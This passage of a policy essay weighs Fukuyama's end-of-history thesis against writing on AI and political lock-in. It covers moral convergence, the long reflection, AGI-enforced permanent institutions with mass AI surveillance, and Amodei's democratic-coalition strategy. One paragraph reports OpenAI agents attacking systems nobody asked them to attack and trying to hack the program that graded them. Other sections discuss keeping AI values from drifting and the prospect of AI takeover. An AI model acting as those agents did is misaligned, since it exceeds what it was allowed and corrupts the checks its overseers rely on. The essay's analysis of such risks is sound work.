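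Some of today's agreement also results from pressure. The Mormon Church banned polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the spread of democratic values after the Second World War as another example, and in a note to *Convergence and Compromise* they cite *The End of History and the Last Man* on this point. The citation is odd because Fukuyama thinks democracy spread mainly by meeting human needs. If it spread mainly through pressure, its popularity is weaker evidence for his premise 2. But pressure better explains how West Germany became a democracy than why it remained one after the occupation ended.

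MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who set out from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, but could be very far apart after a hundred miles. The authors model this as independent random motion, in which the expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would put the views ten times as far apart. The model assumes that nothing pulls the views back together, which someone who believes in convergence would deny. Shared needs or good arguments might keep the distance small however long people reflected.

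Moral progress does not reassure them much either. Liberal values may have spread because they helped industrial economies grow, and that advantage could disappear once human labour has no economic value. This directly challenges Fukuyama, who also links democracy to industrial development. Many groups also won better treatment by speaking up for themselves. Chickens can't do this, and people could design digital minds that never do.

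Their main argument is a dilemma. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so alien that people refuse to learn or act on them. If there are none, people who start with different intuitions have little reason to reach the same moral views. Even two utilitarians who agreed that only pleasure matters would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently.

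Goldstein and Salib answer that people who avoid moral truth by cutting themselves off from argument give up the chance to spread their own views, while those who argue in public risk being persuaded. They acknowledge that this favours progress only if true ideas win out over merely catchy ones in open debate, and social media gives some reason to doubt that they do.

Fukuyama's thesis is compatible with disagreement about the good, because liberal institutions exist largely for people who disagree. MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in compromise than in convergence. For example, if most people wanted an ordinary comfortable utopia and a minority wanted to create as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other reachable galaxies. Arguments like this helped raise MacAskill's estimate of the future's expected value, assuming humanity survives,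 from under 1% of what it could be to between 5% and 10%. Compromise could still fail if a few people held all the power, if a majority banned what a minority valued most, or if groups extorted concessions by threatening to do terrible things. Institutions would have to prevent those failures, which brings MacAskill and Moorhouse closer to Fukuyama's question than their doubts about convergence suggest.

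### Proposals to postpone the settlement

If people don't yet know what is good, they have a reason not to settle the question yet. Ord and MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what a flourishing society would be before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill has written that it would be worth spending many centuries on this.

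In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill describes a viatopia as a halfway stage, a society well placed to reach one of the best possible futures even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He suggests that it would have material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe, a wide range of options still open, and public debate in which better arguments tend to win. The long reflection is one possible version. MacAskill told Wiblin that the idea resembles the US Constitutional Convention, which locked in a process for making decisions and left the outcome open.

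Goldstein and Salib object that such proposals sound liberal but might not be in practice. Liberal societies grow, and growth changes them radically. At 3% a year, an economy becomes roughly 360 times larger in 200 years, so a society that wanted to finish reflecting before such a change would have to prevent even modest growth. They ask whether this would mean banning space settlement and the development of AI. They say that if the long reflection only means continuing to debate and revise values, liberal societies have been doing it for centuries. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* took a similar view of MacAskill's 2022 book, crediting free speech, markets and tolerance with the progress he wants to continue.

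MacAskill had partly answered the objection before they made it. In a note to the newsletter version of his essay, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he wrote that superintelligence could do so much thinking that the reflection might not take long in calendar time. That would remove the need for a 200-year ban on growth, but AI would do most of the reflecting. Goldstein and Salib have a different objection to that version. If the AI reached conclusions that most people rejected, society could either impose them, which would be illiberal, or let the AI argue for them like anyone else, in which case it might persuade very few people.

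A defender could also say that only irreversible steps have to wait. People could keep getting richer on Earth while postponing the settlement of other galaxies. This answers the point about growth better, but someone would still have to stop every country and company from leaving early. That might take a singleton, or at least a treaty with very strong enforcement.

Goldstein and Salib also criticise MacAskill's formal definition, which requires a viatopia to have at least half the expected value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. They imagine a small group of well-meaning people who could seize power, with a 20% chance of creating a society that reaches 50%. Liberal institutions would certainly reach 45%. The coup has an expected value of only 10%, but it offers the only chance of a viatopia. The example shows that the threshold is a poor guide to choosing between gambles, though MacAskill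 never says that people should maximise the chance of crossing it. In his notes, he also allows for the view that no future achieved through a dictator's seizure of power could be near-best, however good the results.

One commenter on the forum version of the essay suggested that markets could be a viatopia if governments corrected market failures. Another replied that a perfectly efficient market could still leave one person very rich and eight billion in misery, and the first agreed that redistribution would also be needed.

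Even an open-ended process needs protection from people who want to end it. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. They warn that this might require some of the same methods as locking in a particular set of values. Whoever set up such a process would have to decide which kinds of change to permit, and a mistake could be as hard to correct as any other form of lock-in.

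## Could AI hold one political order in place?

No government has ever been able to guarantee its own survival, so a permanent political mistake has never been possible. *AGI and Lock-in*, a Forethought paper by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, makes the most detailed argument that AI could change this, though it does not cite Fukuyama. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue that an institution with AGI could pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim only that this would be feasible, and allow that almost nobody might want to build an institution whose goals they couldn't later change.

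### Storage, obedience and defence

The argument starts from the fact that writing preserves a founder's words but not the founder's judgement. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never imagined. An institution with AGI could instead store a mind, such as a digital copy of a human brain or an AI that had spent a long time discussing hard cases with the founders. Later officials could start it up and ask it about a new case.

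Comparing digital copies also makes it possible to correct errors. Suppose, for example, that each copy of a file has a 1% chance of having a particular bit wrong. Using the value that most copies have would give the wrong bit about 0.03% of the time with three copies and about 0.001% with five. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would keep copies in many places, where no single earthquake or meteor could destroy them all.

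Storing an AI's values perfectly doesn't guarantee that it will keep following them. An AI that runs a country has to keep learning, and learning could change its values if they are mixed up with its other knowledge, as they are in people. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting the original AI for important decisions and giving several copies the evidence in different orders. If the copies disagreed, something other than the original values might be affecting their verdicts. AIs doing routine work could be reset often to a tested state, under supervisors with less exposure to whatever might corrupt them. If some argument kept destabilising the AIs, the institution could use a simpler system to recognise it and keep it away from them. In the extreme case, the institution could halt philosophy or technological progress altogether.

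The paper's authors are least certain about whether AI would obey, which requires both giving it the intended values and keeping those values from drifting. They think this would be easier for an institution without rivals, because human-level AI would be enough and the institution could use slow, expensive methods of checking. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift.

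In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Nobody could trust such agents to enforce a constitution. But the incident is weak evidence about what a patient institution could build after decades of research. Finnveden and colleagues also think that if alignment fails, the likely result is rule by misaligned AI, not a return to normal politics.

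Defence looks easier, provided the institution already has uncontested military and economic superiority. It could build loyal AIs that far outnumber people and, if necessary, assign one to watch each person. Renting computing power comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and the authors expect the price to fall. Lighter surveillance might be enough, since the institution would mainly need to stop people building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or escaping into parts of space it didn't control. Copies spread around the world and energy sources that didn't need sunlight would protect it from most natural disasters. Aliens could still overthrow it, and the authors are unsure about hacks that might spread through a very centralised system.

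They call the defence step solid, but it concerns only how a dominant institution would stay dominant. It doesn't explain how one would arise.

### What has ended governments before

Finnveden and colleagues respond to the objection that every past attempt to make a political order permanent has failed. They list the causes of those failures and argue that AGI could remove each one.

| Cause of change | Example | How AGI might remove it |
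|---|---|---|
| Foreign pressure | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a world war after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Death and succession | New leaders changed the ideology of the Soviet Union and communist China | AIs don't age, and new medicine might stop people ageing |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Inventions might run out, or never help the weak enough to threaten a dominant power |
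| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or stand aside | Loyal machines replace soldiers and police |

The entry on technology is relevant to Fukuyama's condition that History can't end while technology is still developing. The condition seems too strong for an order that rests on force, because a sufficiently dominant power could keep its position even as technology advanced. It is more plausible for the kind of ending Fukuyama had in mind, because an invention could change what people need from a government even if they had no way to overthrow it.

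Copying minds might remove several causes of political change at once. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, which does not cite Fukuyama either, MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have copied his own mind and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. There would have been no succession and nobody to lead a coup. But every copy of Stalin would presumably want to be in charge. Finnveden and colleagues see this problem with copying people in general, and expect purpose-built AI to be more reliable.

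### How small risks add up

An invented example shows how stable a permanent order would need to be. Suppose an order has the same chance, p, of collapsing every year. Its chance of lasting n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the yearly risk is 1%, the order has a 37% chance of lasting 100 years and about a 0.004% chance of lasting 1,000. If the yearly risk is one in a million, it has a 99.9% chance of lasting 1,000 years but a 37% chance of lasting a million.

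Removing most of the causes of collapse would therefore not be enough. If the four causes in the table each contributed a quarter of the 1% risk and AGI removed three of them, the order would have only an 8% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

But the risk doesn't have to start out tiny. MacAskill points out that leaders who were secure for ten years could use that time to make themselves secure for another twenty, then forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In the invented example, if the yearly risk began at 1% and halved every ten years, the order would have about an 82% chance of never collapsing.

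Nobody could confirm such low risks from experience. An order with a 1% yearly risk of collapse has a better than one in three chance of surviving a century, so a century of survival would be weak evidence that the yearly risk was one in a million instead. Someone who was 90% sure that the risk was one in a million, and otherwise believed it was 1%, should give the order only about a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the enforcement system is worse than its designers think.

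### Longer lives and longer rule

Fukuyama told Walker that life extension would be a disaster for society, although he understands why individuals want it. He cites Fidel Castro and Francisco Franco, who lived well past "what should have been the end of their political lives". He thinks it would be worse if a whole generation never went away, because a society sometimes opens up to new political possibilities only when one generation replaces another.

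An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, suggests that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. Presumably most dictators lose power in some other way before old age would end their rule.

That estimate assumes that dictators still face all the other dangers. Ageing matters more when the other dangers are smaller. Suppose, in another invented case, that a dictator has a 10% yearly risk of losing power to coups or wars and a 1% yearly risk of dying. His expected rule is about nine years, and abolishing death would raise it to ten. If AGI had already cut the other risks to 0.1%, abolishing death would raise his expected rule from about 90 years to 1,000.

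Sandberg's figure also leaves out voters, who are central to Fukuyama's worry about generations. A long-lived electorate could keep old views in power without any dictator. Fukuyama goes too far in saying that social change would never happen without generational turnover, since people sometimes change their minds. Goldstein and Salib even expect longer lives to improve liberal institutions, because someone who expects to live for thousands of years has selfish reasons to care about the distant future. But long-lived voters might well care about the future without being willing to share power with newcomers.

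### Amodei's "eternal 1991"

Most writing on lock-in treats it as a danger, but in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei describes a lasting political order that he would welcome. He mentions Fukuyama, writes that the final triumph of liberal democracy "hasn't happened yet", and sketches how AI might bring it about.

He calls his plan an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to the same resources. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining autocracies would eventually be better off giving up than fighting a stronger opponent. If the coalition could turn its lead into a durable advantage, the result might be an "eternal 1991"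 in which "Fukuyama's dreams are realized".

This part of Amodei's plan relies on power. A government that holds elections to get medicine or avoid a war has not accepted that elections are better, and it might cancel them if the coalition weakened. Amodei also relies on persuasion. He hopes democracies could provide information and AI services that dictators can't block. Dissidents might each have an AI adviser as skilled as Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. Better health and education might also make people less drawn to authoritarian leaders, and the whole world might want to copy improved democracies.

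Fukuyama's thesis depends on persuasion. Power could help by keeping channels of information open, but it could also make persuasion harder, because a model of government is less attractive when it comes with a military threat. It would also be hard to tell afterwards whether persuasion or power had worked.

Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to promote democracy and peace in the way he expects it to improve health, and he worries that better surveillance and propaganda will help autocrats. He thinks AI might favour democracy everywhere, but only if democracies control the most powerful AI. So the persuasion in his plan depends on the coalition first winning the contest for power.

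In his 2026 essays, Amodei still supports the coalition but is more concerned about its members. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second only to the Chinese Communist Party among the actors who might use AI to seize or abuse power. Today's rulers need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, but machines might not. Amodei therefore wants to arm democracies within limits, and to ban them from using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home. He also fears a world of several AI-powered autocracies that cannot defeat one another but can each repress their own people.

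The same essay raises the possibility that autocracy will become unacceptable in an age of powerful AI, much as feudalism became unworkable after the industrial revolution. Democracy would then be the only viable form of government for a good future. This conclusion resembles Fukuyama's, but it rests on fear of autocracy rather than satisfaction with democracy. The comparison with feudalism is weak because industry made feudalism harder to sustain, whereas Amodei fears that AI will make autocracy easier to sustain.

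Amodei's position changed most in September 2026. In 2024 he had wanted the coalition to scale up quickly, but *We Must Pace the Frontier* calls for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and their governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. He still wants the United States to keep its lead. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* (2026) also argues that democracies must lead in AI.

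In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a slight advantage in AI models would become military domination when energy, manufacturing and alliances also matter. He also asks how China would react, and why the United States should expect to control an AI powerful enough to outweigh everything else. Amodei's best answer, from the January essay, is that each generation of AI helps to build the next, so a leader may pull further ahead. This explains how a lead in AI could grow, but not how the leader would turn it into weapons and factories before its rivals responded. A lead that grew so fast would also make the question of control more pressing.

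### Could a dominant institution arise?

A coalition strong enough to make its adversaries give up would be close to the dominant institution that *AGI and Lock-in* assumes. Goldstein and Salib object that no such institution has ever existed. They think lock-in is mainly a question about institutions, and that the paper passes over this question. They see no obvious path to dominance if AGI emerges in liberal democracies, because elections, separation of powers and individual rights exist to stop anyone from gaining that much control.

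Finnveden and colleagues suggest one way this could happen: groups with different values agree on a compromise and build AIs to enforce it. Goldstein and Salib reply that contracts, elections and legislation already provide commitments of various strengths and lengths. They see no clear reason why the parties would prefer such a strong and long-lasting commitment.

MacAskill thinks dominance could arise without such an agreement. If AI greatly speeds up its own development, one country or alliance could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Its leaders might then entrench themselves just to get through a dangerous period, since surveillance that catches people making biological weapons also catches rebels. He adds that power could become fixed without a dominant institution. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, the first groups to settle them might keep them indefinitely.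 His personal judgement is that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future might be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

Goldstein and Salib identify a real gap, but the institutions they rely on restrain rulers within a country. Nothing in the US Constitution stops the United States from becoming far stronger than every other country, and many voters might welcome it. Under Amodei's plan, democracies would seek that kind of superiority. Domestic institutions could still influence how a dominant democracy behaved if they could control an army that no longer needed soldiers.

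MacAskill's case has gaps too. It depends on very rapid progress in AI and on no rival catching up, sabotaging the leader or starting a war in time. He cites Stalin, Pol Pot and others to show that rulers often try to entrench themselves, but this doesn't show that they can succeed. Pol Pot lost power to a Vietnamese invasion within four years. A dominant institution seems plausible enough to plan for, though nobody has shown that one is likely.

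### What could a democracy make permanent?

A dominant democracy might want to use the same tools to stay democratic. MacAskill speculates that this process may have started long ago. The founders of the United States wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted more than two centuries. If their country led the transition to AGI and built AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders would have shaped the very long-term future. He compares restarting an AI that understood the original constitution to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

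The comparison also shows the danger of holding a political order in place. The founders' constitution stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and protected that clause from amendment. Ghosts faithful to the original bargain would have enforced that clause. The constitution improved because later generations could change it.

Goldstein and Salib base part of their case for democracy on its ability to correct mistakes. Voters who don't know which policy is best can still notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge. They can also change the rules by amending the constitution or reforming the voting system.

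Permanence would therefore do least harm if it covered only what voters need to correct mistakes, such as regular elections and the freedom to criticise and organise. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposes that autonomous weapons be subject to court orders and legislation as well as to senior human overseers, which fits this approach. A rule that no autonomous weapon may help cancel an election would limit the use of force without making any policy permanent.

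But someone would still have to interpret the rule. Britain delayed the general election due in 1940 until 1945, with Parliament's approval, and few people regard that as a coup. A machine that allowed no delays might have forced an election during the Blitz, but allowing exceptions for emergencies would give an aspiring dictator a reason to declare an emergency. If nobody could overrule the machine, any mistake in how it interpreted "democracy" could become permanent as well.

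Deciding who should have a vote is even harder. Goldstein and Salib would write many of their proposed limits on AI voting into the constitution. But they admit that the right rules depend partly on whether AIs have welfare that matters morally, which nobody knows yet. A permanent limit might exclude beings who deserve a say. If an ordinary majority could change the limit, it might create enough loyal AI voters to stay in power forever.

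Making the basic rules slow rather than impossible to change might be safer. An amendment could require large majorities in two elections ten years apart, or AI enforcement could expire unless voters renewed it. Either rule would make a sudden seizure of power harder while leaving later generations a way out. Neither would save democracy from citizens who opposed it for decades, and though a stronger lock might, it could do so only by overruling them.
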